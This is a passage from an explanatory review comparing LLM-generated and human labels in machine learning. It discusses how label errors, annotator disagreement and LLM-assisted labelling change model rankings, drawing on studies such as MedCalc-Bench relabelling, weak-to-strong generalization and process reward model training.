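| Sentiment | Mistral Nemo | 43% | 59% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | IndicBERT | 50% | 63% | 0.24 | 0.26 |
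| Sentiment | BanglaBERT | 52% | 63% | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Hatefulness | Mistral Nemo | 95% | 89% | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Hatefulness | IndicBERT | 94% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Hatefulness | BanglaBERT | 94% | 93% | 0.48 | 0.48 |

On topic and sentiment, every model's accuracy was 11 to 21 points higher on the human labels than on Claude's, because people chose the default answers, Other and Neutral, more often than Claude did. On topic, people chose Other for 291 of the 500 comments and Claude chose it for 169, so a program that always answers Other would score 58% on the human labels and 34% on Claude's. RemBERT and BanglaBERT both scored 58% on the human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.09, the same as that program. On sentiment, IndicBERT and BanglaBERT scored the same on the human labels as a program that always answers Neutral, with 63% accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.26. RemBERT's topic accuracy was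 19 points higher on the human labels, but its lead over always answering Other fell from five points to zero.

The ranking on hatefulness reversed, with Mistral Nemo first by one point on Claude's labels and last by four points on the human labels. But one point is only about five comments, and a macro-F1 of 0.48 or 0.49 means that all three models missed nearly every hateful comment. On sentiment, the order depended more on the metric than on the labels, since Mistral Nemo had the lowest accuracy and the highest macro-F1 under both label sources.

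Some of these scores cannot come from the same 500 comments. People labelled 46 of the 500 as hateful, so a model that detects none of those 46 can reach at most 90.8% accuracy. The published results give IndicBERT and BanglaBERT 93% accuracy, but their macro-F1 is that of a model that detects no hateful comments. If some scores came from other comments, this comparison has the same weakness as the one with car adverts.

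*How Correct Is Your Answer?* tested its automatic grading method, Context-Aware Precision (CAP), against synthetic and human labels for the same answers. CAP turns the question and the reference answer into one statement, and the question and the candidate answer into another. A pretrained language model then estimates how far each statement implies the other. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote each candidate answer to fit an assigned class, one of eight ordered from exact to contradictory, and people later relabelled 1,638 of the answers. The Spearman correlation between CAP's scores and the labels, which is 100 when the two orderings match perfectly, was 66.87 for the synthetic labels and 69.89 for the human ones.

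The result was stable even though the human and synthetic labels often differed. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.779, which with eight classes of similar size means that about one answer in five changed class. Most of these changes were between neighbouring classes, so they altered the order only a little. CAP also had little opportunity to fit patterns specific to Haiku's labels. The researchers used those labels to set two weights and to choose among existing language models, but did not train the grader on them, so there was no particular reason for CAP's scores to match Haiku's labels on the disputed answers. The slight rise also fits the theory, because label errors unrelated to a method's scores weaken its correlation with the labels.

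With both sets of labels, CAP gives incomplete answers higher scores than complete answers that add correct extra information, although the researchers rank the complete ones higher. Changing the labels lowered the average score of incomplete answers from 83.6 to 78.0, still far above the score of about 50 for the complete answers with extra information. The researchers did not rescore the rival methods on the human labels, so we don't know whether CAP's lead over them would have changed.

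Scores also moved little in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), where a second LLM relabelled 1,065 test items and agreed with the original labeller on 96.5% of them. The student's overall accuracy could therefore change by at most 3.5 points, and it fell by 0 to 1.5 points on the five groups of items reported. The two LLMs agreed on 89% of the items the student got wrong, so most of its errors counted as errors under either set of labels. But no people labelled these items, and the comparison would not reveal a mistake that both LLMs made.

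### Corrected labels and the order of models

Northcutt and colleagues found the reversal on ImageNet's mislabelled photographs, but not on its full test set. It also appeared among 13 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The small network VGG-11 beat the larger VGG-19 on the pictures with corrected labels. It would also have won on the whole test set if the share of such pictures had been about five percentage points higher.

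How likely a reversal is on a real test set therefore depends on how many of its labels are wrong. For ImageNet, the original count was too low. Crowd workers checked only the 5,440 photographs that an algorithm had flagged, and they rejected the original label on 2,916 of them, about 6% of the whole set. Experts then reviewed a sample that included unflagged photographs and found problems with 16% of the unflagged ones, which raised the estimated error rate for the whole set to about 20%.

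Most of these problems have no single right answer, because the photograph shows several of the classes or fits none of the labels offered. Experts found one clearly better label for 17.7% of the flagged photographs and 3.2% of the unflagged ones. Those rates imply that relabeling is justified for about 5% of ImageNet. That is still below the threshold of about 9% at which ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50, although the models might behave differently on errors the algorithm missed.

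The corrections also contain errors. Workers spent about five seconds on each photograph, and experts spent about 67. On the same flagged photographs, the workers replaced the original label with the algorithm's suggestion 24.7% of the time, compared with 17.7% for the experts, who more often decided that neither label fitted. A model can therefore still rank higher on "corrected" labels by matching a mistake.

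### Which labels are wrong

A lower score on human labels can come from errors in the labels as well as errors by the model. For the car adverts, the researchers looked at 60 cases in which the student and the human label disagreed, and the human label was wrong in about a third of them. Annotators had often overlooked a feature that the advert named outright, such as "Immobiliser" or "6 Cd Changer", and one had matched "DAB Radio" to an exterior trim pack. The student's real mistakes were mostly on indirect wording, such as "front and rear sensors" for a feature that the catalogue calls Park Distance Control.

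As a rough calculation, suppose that a third of the student's 674 false alarms were correct answers, and that a third of its 962 misses were features the human annotator had matched wrongly. Its F1 on the human-labelled adverts would then rise from 55% to about 67%, almost as high as its score on Gemini's labels.

That estimate favors the student. With only 60 cases, the true share of human errors could easily be ten points higher or lower. The audit also covered only disagreements, so it could not find mistakes that the student and the annotator shared. Nobody checked Gemini's labels in the same way. Two other LLMs, instructed to reject only clear errors, reviewed 1,445 of Gemini's matches and rejected 1.5% and 2.3% of them, but they did not look for features that Gemini had missed.

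In this project, Cohen's kappa was 0.641 between two people and 0.682 between a person and Gemini. The researchers claim only that Gemini is as reliable as one more human annotator, and the higher kappa is not enough to conclude that it is better. The human figure comes from 108 mentions that more than one person had matched, while Gemini's comes from 1,301, and the two samples may differ in difficulty. The researchers had also adjusted Gemini's instructions on those same 1,301 mentions to bring its answers closer to the human ones.

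The average combines very different results for easy and hard cases. Gemini gave exactly the same answer as people 82.3% of the time when they had matched a mention to no feature, but only 13.8% of the time when they had matched it to four or more. An audit of the mentions with several matches attributed most of the disagreements to people adding features that the advert only implied or making plain mistakes.

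Two people, by contrast, disagreed mostly because one left out features that the other had matched. Of 118 pairs of answers, 62 were identical, 53 differed in this way, and in three the two people chose different features. When a model finds a feature that the annotators overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm, so the test favours a cautious model over a thorough one. The labeller that missed 40% of toxic comments distorted its test in the same way.

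### Human labels made with an LLM's help

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested a seemingly cheap way to get human labels, which is to have people review an LLM's labels. In the study, 410 crowd workers assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. The main comparison used 200 quotations about COVID-19 vaccination in New York and 20 possible themes. Five people judged each quotation without help, and another five saw GPT-4's suggestions. In each group, a theme counted if at least three of the five people chose it.

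GPT-4's labels stayed the same. Its average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. For the theme of trust and relationships with community organisations, the score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. Meta's Llama gained about as much, from 0.44 to 0.79, when people reviewed its suggestions instead of GPT-4's. Every comparison used the same quotations, so the difference between the adverts that complicates *Auto-Features* does not arise.

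GPT-4's suggestions changed the scores, and they also changed what someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have concluded from the labels. People assigned the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 quotations when working alone and to 19 when they had the suggestions.

Some suggestions may have helped people notice themes they would otherwise have missed. The experiment has no independent answer key, so there is no way to tell this apart from people deferring to the suggestions. Either way, the assisted labels may favour other LLMs as well as GPT-4. GPT-4's and Llama's labels agreed with each other (F1 0.62) much more than either set agreed with those of people working alone, so a label that moves towards GPT-4's probably also moves towards Llama's.

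A smaller test found much less influence. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators reviewed an LLM's sentiment and emotion labels for 40 pieces of text, and agreement was between 70% and 80%. When the researchers hid the LLM's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer. This test is too small to outweigh an experiment with 410 people. The difference may also depend on the task, since an LLM's labels can change fewer answers when people would have agreed with them anyway.

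A team can keep an independent reference by collecting human judgements before showing anyone the LLM's. In *EduPanel* (2026), a project on grading teaching videos, 12 experts scored every video without help, then saw the AI's scores and could revise their own. *EduPanel* kept the average of the unaided scores, excluding the highest and lowest, as a separate reference. It also planted errors among the AI's scores to test whether the experts would notice them.

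### Experts who disagree

Expert labels can be unreliable. For *SciEval* (2026), a benchmark of science teaching materials, two science education researchers labelled 29 lessons. They agreed on 60.6% of the labels, with a kappa of only 0.227. They then set shared decision rules and revised their labels before moving on to the full set.

*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports similar trouble with evaluative language, such as expressions of feeling or moral judgement. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does and can handle more than two labellers. On whether a passage was evaluative, alpha was 0.38 among linguists in training and 0.30 when the comparison included a senior researcher. On expressions of feeling, three LLMs agreed with the senior researcher at 0.37 to 0.47, while the trainees agreed among themselves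 at 0.23. An LLM could therefore score well or badly on this task depending on whose labels the test used.

Sometimes all the human labels come from one person. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), an author graded 500 English translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, as valid or as containing a minor or a major error. A panel of LLMs gave the same grade to 72.4% of them (kappa 0.559). Of the 117 translations in which the panel found a major error, the author agreed on 85, called 26 minor errors and accepted 6. The panel seems too strict, but most of these disagreements are about how serious an error is, and another expert might have separated minor from major errors differently.

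Low agreement does not by itself reorder models, but errors shared between training and test labels can, as with synthetic labels. A model can learn the habits of the annotators who labelled its training data, and those habits will raise its score on a test labelled by the same people.

Hardy (2025), in *All that Glitters*, examined ratings of classroom teaching in which even the expert raters were very unreliable. By the usual metrics, small trained models matched the ratings so well that they looked "super-human". Using methods that allowed for the unreliable labels, Hardy found accidental correlations and racial biases in both the models' and the people's ratings. On some tasks the small models could cut human costs by 80% while reducing bias, but using GPT models' ratings as an aid would have made people's final ratings worse.

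Careless or dishonest raters can also change a ranking. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2025) found that if 10% of the votes are of poor quality, a model can move by up to five places. The bad votes may come from careless visitors or from people who want a particular model to win. Collecting more votes does not remove the effect of the dishonest ones if their share stays the same.

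### Facts and judgements

How to handle a faulty human label depends on whether people can check the right answer. They can check whether an advert mentions an immobiliser, for example, or whether a database query returns the right rows. In such cases, someone can correct the label and score the models again. If the score on human labels then rises, the original gap was partly a measurement error.

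Many factual tasks still need rules for unclear cases. If a car advert says "alloys", the label could include every alloy wheel in the catalogue or only the set on that car. The instructions for Gemini in *Auto-Features* specified the set on that car. An early version asked for every plausible match, and Gemini linked the word to 23 different wheels. Both answers are consistent with the advert, but a model that has learned one rule will lose points on labels made under the other.

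Shared rules make annotators more consistent, but two people who follow the same bad rule will agree and both be wrong. Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025), in *Beyond Agreement*, argue on these grounds that education researchers rely too heavily on agreement between raters. They suggest also asking whether the labels help improve learning. For instance, if a label marks a tutor's action as good teaching, researchers can check whether students learned more after tutors did it. This lets them compare a human and a synthetic label without assuming that either is right.

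On other questions, such as whether a joke is offensive, people may disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose 60% of people would call a joke offensive. A panel of three would have a majority for "offensive" about 65% of the time, so two separate panels of three would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. Even two panels of 25 would differ in about a quarter of cases. A model's score on that joke would therefore depend on which panel labeled it.

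*The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) found this problem in safety ratings of 990 conversations. When only a few raters judged each conversation, the majority label was unreliable for a significant portion of the conversations, and even a unanimous label could be unreliable. Some of the variation followed systematic patterns within and between groups of raters, so the label could depend on which groups the raters came from.

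A test with soft labels can keep the information about disagreement that a majority label discards. If 60% of people find a comment offensive, a model that gives a probability of 0.95 and one that gives 0.60 are both correct against the majority label, but only 0.60 matches how people respond. A soft label can still hide a split between groups. If 80% of one group and 40% of an equally large group find the comment offensive, the overall figure is again 60%, which matches neither group.

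## Experiments that change only the training labels

In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled training experiment with two sets of labels, both made with help from language models, for the same medical questions. Physicians then answered 50 of the test questions, providing an outside check on each set of labels.

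### How MedCalc-Bench got its labels

MedCalc-Bench is a public 2024 benchmark of 11,100 questions. Each question gives a model a patient's case notes and asks for one of 55 medical scores. One is the LACE score, which estimates a patient's risk of readmission to hospital. A patient might get 4 points for a four-day stay, 3 for an emergency admission, 2 for other illnesses and 2 for recent emergency visits, for a total of 11. The model has to find these facts in the notes and apply the scoring rule. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the label.

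The benchmark's labels were produced in much the same way. GPT-3.5 matched notes with suitable scores, GPT-4 extracted the facts, and hand-written Python scripts did the arithmetic. Each step introduced errors. GPT-3.5 paired a patient who had low blood sugar with a correction meant for high blood sugar. GPT-4 apparently mistook a haemoglobin value of 17.1 for the patient's albumin, which can't be that high. The resulting label was −2.75, though the notes don't contain enough information to answer the question. One script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice.

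Ye and colleagues audited the labels in three phases, so that physicians would spend their time on the most doubtful ones. They first had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro check all 1,047 test labels five times against the notes, the extracted facts and the scoring rule. They flagged the 279 labels (26.6%) for which at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. A physician reviewed seven of these and agreed with Gemini each time.

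Next, Gemini answered the questions without seeing the original labels. It could search the web, run code and answer "unknown". The researchers again ran it five times and generally kept an answer only if four runs agreed. This produced new labels for 887 test questions and for 4,593 of the 5,183 training questions they tried. On 286 of the 887 test questions, the new label was "unknown" or differed from the original by more than 5%.

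Three physicians answered 50 of these disputed questions, in most cases without seeing either label. Their answers matched the new labels on 37 questions and the original labels on 10.

The choice of labels also changed the scores of finished models. In February 2026, four leading language models scored between 62.5% and 69.4% on the original labels of the 887 questions, and 16 to 23 points higher on the new ones. The increase varied between models by about 7 points, as much as the original scores did, so relabelling could have changed their ranking. Some of the increase may come from errors that these models share with Gemini.

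### Two copies of one model

Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. Each copy wrote eight answers to each question. An answer earned 90% of the reward for matching the label and 10% for having a readable format, and training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely. Both runs used the same question order, settings and computing time.

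| Test | Trained on original labels | Trained on new labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 questions with physicians' labels | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 questions with Gemini's new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

Both copies had started at 28% on the physicians' questions. The new labels also gave better results on the 887 questions under all nine combinations of training settings the researchers tried.

Both sets of training labels were synthetic, so synthetic labels are not necessarily worse. How a team produces them can matter as much as whether it uses them. Gemini was a stronger model than GPT-4, could look up the scoring rules, and could decline to answer.

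The size of the benefit is less certain. On the 887 questions, the copy trained on Gemini's labels had an advantage because Gemini had also labelled the test. The physicians' labels avoid this problem, but Ye and colleagues chose those 50 questions from the cases where the original and new labels disagreed most, so the choice of training labels should matter most there. About 32% of the 887 questions are disputed. If the 13.5-point gap held on all of them and the two copies did equally well on the rest, the gap across the whole set would be about 4 points when scored against physicians' labels.

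The test also has only 50 questions, so a 13.5-point gap is about seven answers. The published 95% interval for the gap, 10.6 to 16.6 points, is too narrow to include the uncertainty from a test this small. It seems to describe how much accuracy varied between versions of the models saved late in training.

Much of the gap may come from learning when to answer "unknown". The original labels always give a value, so the copy trained on them was never rewarded for answering "unknown". Of the 887 new test labels, 66 (7.4%) are "unknown", so these questions alone could account for most of the gap of almost 9 points. "Unknown" labels may also have contributed to the result on the physicians' 50 questions, because Ye and colleagues treated every "unknown" as a maximal disagreement when they selected those questions.

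The researchers never scored the two trained copies on the original labels, so the experiment does not show a ranking reversal. A reversal is still plausible, because the copy trained on the original labels could have learned their repeatable errors, such as the double counting in the Glasgow Coma Scale. With 32% of the questions disputed, the 2d bound is 64 points, so the known gap can't rule out a reversal.

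The advantage nearly disappeared on other medical questions. Ye and colleagues tested both copies on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, and on two later revisions of MedCalc-Bench with many new questions. The copy trained on the new labels led by 0.2 to 1.9 points, about one point on average. The better labels therefore didn't reduce accuracy on these tests, but most of the gain was specific to the original task.

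The physicians' answers are also open to dispute. Some notes describe several visits over weeks or months, and the question doesn't specify which day the score is for. Guidelines also differ. An older US rule multiplies a high methadone dose by 12 to get the equivalent morphine dose, while the current rule multiplies it by 4.7. Only one physician answered each question, so the study doesn't show how often two physicians would have disagreed.

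### Small classifiers trained on cheap labels

Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared synthetic labels with the original labels of four text datasets. They labeled the training texts with two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5 (3 billion and 7 billion parameters), then trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, five times on each set of labels. The training texts were the same throughout, so differences in accuracy come from the labels or from chance variation between runs.

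Average accuracy was as follows. The last two columns show attempts to repair the 7B model's labels.

| Dataset | Original labels | 3B labels | 7B labels | 7B, uncertain labels replaced | 7B, unstable labels replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 93.8% | 93.3% | 93.0% | 93.3% | 93.5% |
| Ecommerce (product categories) | 96.3% | 66.1% | 92.7% | 91.8% | 95.1% |
| Manifestos (political stance) | 83.6% | 66.0% | 71.5% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
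| Toxic (hateful and offensive tweets) | 91.1% | 86.9% | 83.9% | 81.6% | 89.2% |

On film reviews, the source of the labels hardly mattered. On Ecommerce, the 3B model's labels lowered accuracy from 96.26% to 66.05%, while the 7B model's labels lowered it by only 3.5 points. The larger labeller was not always better, since the 7B model's labels gave the lower average on Toxic.

Accuracy understates the damage on datasets with rare classes. On Manifestos, macro-F1 fell from 79.4% with the original labels to 41.9% with the 3B model's labels. Lu and Smith read the errors and found that both the labeller and the student did poorly on the less common classes. Students trained on synthetic labels also stopped improving earlier as the researchers added training texts, which one would expect if the labeller's errors are systematic.

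Synthetic labels also made the students less consistent between runs. On Manifestos, 82% of RoBERTa's predictions were the same in all five runs with the original labels, compared with 50% with the 3B model's labels and 30% with the 7B model's. A team that trains once on each label source could therefore pick the worse one by chance. On Toxic, accuracy with the 7B model's labels had a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs, more than the 3-point difference between the two labellers.

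Lu and Smith tried two repairs that used some of the original labels. In one, they replaced the 5% or 25% of labels about which the 7B model was least certain. This lowered average accuracy on every dataset except IMDB, although it raised macro-F1 on Manifestos and Toxic. Evidently, the model was often wrong when it seemed confident. In the other repair, they asked the model for each label several times, with different examples in the prompt, and used the original label wherever its answers changed. This recovered between 57% and 84% of the lost accuracy, depending on the dataset. On Manifestos, it also made the students almost as consistent as those trained on the original labels.

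Both repairs replaced doubtful labels with the original ones, so some of the benefit comes from the original labels, not just from filtering. Lu and Smith did not try to repair the 3B model's labels, so it is unclear how much of the 30-point loss on Ecommerce such a repair could recover.

These labellers were small even by 2025 standards. Hakimi and colleagues' GPT-5.2 labels compared much better with human labels, but were also far more numerous.

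### A better score on different test labels

*Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts, 2025) reports that student models trained on an LLM's labels did better than those trained on human labels. Cognitive distortions are habits of biased thinking, such as concluding from one failed interview that you will never find a job. The researchers used 2,530 messages in which people described their problems, and which annotators had labelled with ten kinds of distortion. Where two annotators labelled the same message, they agreed only 33.7% of the time.

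Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4o label every message five times, and kept a label if it appeared in at least four of the five runs. They trained MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa adapted to text about mental health, on the different sets of labels. When the task was to name the main distortion, it scored a weighted F1 of 0.559 after training on one set of GPT-4 labels and 0.384 after training on the human labels.

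But the researchers tested each student against labels from the same source as its training labels, either GPT-4 or humans. They warn that the two F1 scores are not directly comparable, and they rescale each one by what random guessing would achieve. After rescaling, the student trained on GPT-4's labels still scores higher, 0.438 to 0.257. The rescaling corrects for how common each distortion is under the two label sources, but the two students are still tested against different labels.

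The result shows that GPT-4's labels are easier to predict than the human ones, but not that a student trained on them would agree better with people. Sharma and colleagues also removed messages from both the training and test sets when the LLM gave no stable answer. Its labels are probably hardest to predict on those messages, so removing them may have contributed to the result.

Labels can be easy to predict without being right. If a program labelled every message by its length, its labels would be perfectly consistent and a student model could learn the rule from a few examples. GPT-4's labels agreed well across the five runs (Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.78), and GPT-4o's agreed moderately (0.63). Yet under the same instructions, GPT-4 labelled 38% of the messages as containing emotional reasoning and GPT-4o only 12%. At least one model must be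 consistently wrong, or the two must be applying different definitions.

The researchers also asked three psychology experts to choose between the GPT-4 label and the human label on 101 messages where the two differed. The experts split about evenly and often disagreed with one another (Fleiss' kappa 0.20). One of them rejected both labels 45% of the time. The human labels are therefore a weak reference too, but testing each student on both sets of labels would still have been more informative. The experts' low agreement suggests that many of the messages don't contain enough information for anyone to label them reliably.

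### When the student beats the teacher

A student can also be more accurate than the model that labelled its training data. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, as a small-scale version of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model usually did better than its teacher when both were tested on true labels.

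They measured the improvement as the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the accuracy the same student reaches when it trains on true labels. Suppose the teacher is right on 60% of the test items, the student trained on its labels is right on 72%, and the ceiling is 90%. The student has recovered 12 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling, or 40%, and is still 18 points below the ceiling. A value of 0% means the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and 100% means the teacher's errors did not lower the student's accuracy.

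The measure becomes unreliable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling. If the teacher scores 88% and the ceiling is 90%, one extra point of accuracy for the student raises the gap recovered by 50 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 items, a one-point difference could easily be luck.

A test on the teacher's own labels cannot show that a student has improved on its teacher. The teacher's predictions match those labels exactly, so it scores 100% and no student can score higher. Whenever a student beats its teacher on human labels, the two therefore rank in the opposite order on the teacher's labels.

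The size of the effect depends on the task. When a GPT-2-level model supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered only about a tenth. Burns and colleagues got better results on the language tasks by also rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers, including when it disagreed with the teacher.

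The student can do this because it has already learned a lot about language before it trains on the teacher's labels, so the labels mainly show it which task to perform. If it trains for too long, though, it starts to learn the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw some students' accuracy on true labels rise and then fall during training. A team with only the teacher's labels would not notice the fall, because the student's agreement with the teacher can keep rising.

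Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect can occur without a large pretrained model. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, they analyse two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. They prove that a wide network trained only on a narrower one's outputs can be more accurate than its teacher if training stops early. They also prove limits on how large the improvement can be.

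The student also gains more when its knowledge complements the teacher's, as Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. If both models make the same mistakes, the student's existing knowledge can't correct the teacher's wrong labels. The paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which could make such gains harder to achieve.

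Smaller students can beat their teachers too. In *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026) had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 write labelled examples in 11 languages for tasks such as sorting texts by topic. They trained smaller models on these examples and tested them on existing datasets. With as few as 50 examples, the smaller models did better on average than Llama did when classifying the same test items. With all the examples, they led by about 10 points on average. The lead was largest for languages with little training data, but fine-tuned students did not beat Llama on sentiment classification.

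That comparison favours the students somewhat. Llama's prompt included ten examples from the human-labelled training data when it wrote the training examples, but none when it classified the test items. Some of the students' advantage may therefore come from information that Llama passed on from the human-labelled examples.

### Adding a few human labels

Pecher and colleagues also trained the same small models on human-labelled data. With up to about 100 examples, fine-tuning on synthetic and on human examples gave similar results. After that, accuracy kept rising with human examples but levelled off with synthetic ones. At 400 examples, accuracy with human data was up to 10 points higher in languages with fewer resources and up to 5 points higher in English and German. More training runs failed outright with synthetic data.

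This experiment changed the texts as well as the labels, so wrong labels may not have caused the plateau. Pecher and colleagues attribute it to a lack of variety in what Llama wrote, and they used no method to increase that variety. The pattern is still useful to a team deciding what to buy, because a comparison at 50 examples would suggest that human data is not worth the money, while one at 400 would suggest that it is.

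Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, measured how the value of synthetic data changes as human labels are added. Their task is to find which aspects of a course a student's review mentions, such as workload or the fairness of exams, and whether the student is happy with each one. They chose the labels, then had OpenAI's GPT-5 nano write 10,000 reviews to fit, so a label is wrong when the review fails to express it. Three annotators checked 610 of the labels, and the majority found the stated aspect in 70% of cases but agreed with both the aspect and the sentiment in only 38%.

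A BERT model trained only on these reviews scored a micro-F1 (an F1 computed from the pooled counts for all aspects) of 0.409 at finding the nine aspects in a synthetic test set and 0.402 at finding them in real student feedback. The same model trained on about 1,980 real reviews with human labels scored 0.767 on real feedback. The first two scores are nearly equal, so comparing only them would not show how much better the model does when trained on real reviews with human labels.

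The ranking of two other models reversed. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, scored higher than a simple method based on word counts on the synthetic test (0.399 to 0.346), but lower on the real feedback (0.322 to 0.360). However, the texts had changed along with the labels, and the scores varied so much between training runs that the reversal may be due to chance.

The synthetic reviews were more useful as a first stage of training. Aperstein and Apartsin trained BERT on them and then on different numbers of real reviews.

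| Real reviews with human labels | Micro-F1 after training on synthetic reviews first |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.59 |
| 500 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 |
| All, about 1,980 | 0.78 |

A model trained first on synthetic reviews and then on 100 real ones did as well as a model trained from scratch on about 250 real reviews. The benefit shrank as the number of real reviews grew. With all the real reviews, the model that started on synthetic reviews scored 0.784 and the other scored 0.767, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On a second collection of real feedback, the scores were 0.753 and 0.751. The synthetic reviews cost about $3 to generate and check, so even a small benefit could be worth having.

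Aperstein and Apartsin also used an LLM to score how well each review expressed its labels. Training on the best-scoring half of the reviews gave a lower sentiment error than training on a random half (0.356 against 0.411). But training on all 10,000 reviews gave 0.351, so discarding the worse half saved computing time without improving the model. Training on only the worst-scoring quarter gave a much higher error of 0.710.

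Synthetic data can lower accuracy when a team already has enough human labels. *RadAnnotate* (Shetty, Goldman and Filkov, 2026) trained models to find body parts and medical findings in chest X-ray reports. The hardest category was uncertain findings, such as "possible edema". Training on only 50 expert-labelled examples gave an F1 of 0.61 on this category. Adding 50 synthetic examples modelled on them raised F1 to 0.71, and adding more made no further difference.

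Shetty and colleagues then added synthetic examples to the full set of expert labels, at a ratio of about three to ten. F1 fell by 2 to 4 points in three of the four categories. It rose slightly for uncertain findings, but that test had only 41 examples. F1 probably fell because the synthetic labels were incomplete. When the researchers checked the synthetic reports against lists of terms that the experts had labelled, 23% to 53% of the matching terms had no label, depending on the category. The check ignores context, so the true share is probably lower. A model trained on such examples would learn to overlook findings, and the models did miss more findings in the same three categories.

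The order of training may explain part of the difference between these two studies. Aperstein and Apartsin trained on synthetic labels first and then on human labels, so the human labels could correct what the model had learned. Shetty and colleagues mixed the two kinds of labels. Li and Zou's result for linear models is consistent with this explanation. However, neither of the first two studies compared sequential and mixed training on the same data, and their tasks also differ.

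### Human labels used to choose the model

Human labels can contribute to a result even when nobody trains on them. In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) re-examined methods for learning from weak labels, which come from cheap, error-prone sources such as keyword rules. Earlier researchers had reported large gains from these methods, but they had typically used a validation set with clean labels to choose the settings and decide when to stop training.

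Zhu and colleagues tried training on those clean labels instead. Even with only five clean examples per class, this used the labels much more efficiently, and most of the advantage of the sophisticated methods disappeared. The earlier comparisons had used the labels for validation but left out the option of training on them.

A fair test therefore gives every method the same human labels, whether the method uses them for training or for validation. The course-review experiment comes close, because at each size it compares a model that started on synthetic reviews with one trained from scratch on the same number of real ones. Lu and Smith's more successful repair lacks such a comparison. They would also need to replace the same number of labels at random to show that the unstable labels were the right ones to replace.

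## Process reward models: a reversal among training targets

Models that check mathematical reasoning are a well-documented case of a ranking reversal. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually as a probability that the step is correct. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. Developers use both kinds for Best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N solutions to the same problem and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Process reward models can also guide a search one step at a time, or reward another model's steps during reinforcement learning.

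### Three ways to label a step

OpenAI's researchers collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels, for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). Labellers marked each step as positive, neutral or negative, where a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress towards the solution. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because a worked solution might have biased them towards one method. In the project's second phase, they stopped at the first negative step, so the steps after it have no labels.

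A language model can do the same job when used as a judge. It checks each paragraph of the solution in turn and stops at the first error.

Monte Carlo estimation labels a solution step without anyone judging the step itself. A language model called the completer continues the solution from that step several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known correct answer. If three of eight continuations reach the right answer, the soft label is the share that succeeded, 3/8 or 0.375. The hard label is 1 because at least one continuation succeeded. It would be 0 only if all eight had failed.

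Both labels estimate the completer's chance of finishing correctly, which depends on the completer and the difficulty of the problem as well as on the step. Suppose a step is correct, but the problem is so hard that the completer finishes it only one time in ten. There is then a 0.9⁸, or 43%, chance that all eight continuations fail and the correct step gets a hard label of 0. If another step is wrong but the completer repairs the mistake one time in ten, there is a 57% chance that at least one continuation succeeds and the wrong step gets a hard label of 1. More continuations would not help the labels distinguish these two steps, because the completer has the same chance of success from both.

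*Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a repaired mistake. The problem asks for two perfect squares that differ by 133 and have the smallest possible sum. The partial solution wrongly factors 133 as 13 × 10. A weak completer continues from this and ends with a fraction. When these factors don't lead to whole numbers, a strong completer switches to 19 × 7 and reaches the right answer, 205, so it labels the wrong step correct.

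A better completer produces fewer labels that place the first error too early and more that place it too late. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones and found that labels placing the first error too early were mostly on questions the completer rarely solves. With a strong completer, labels placing it too late were concentrated on questions the completer usually solves. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tried seven completers on PRM800K's test questions. Their hard labels matched the human ones only 61% to 67% of the time, and a 32-billion-parameter completer did no better than a 1.5-billion-parameter one specialised in mathematics.

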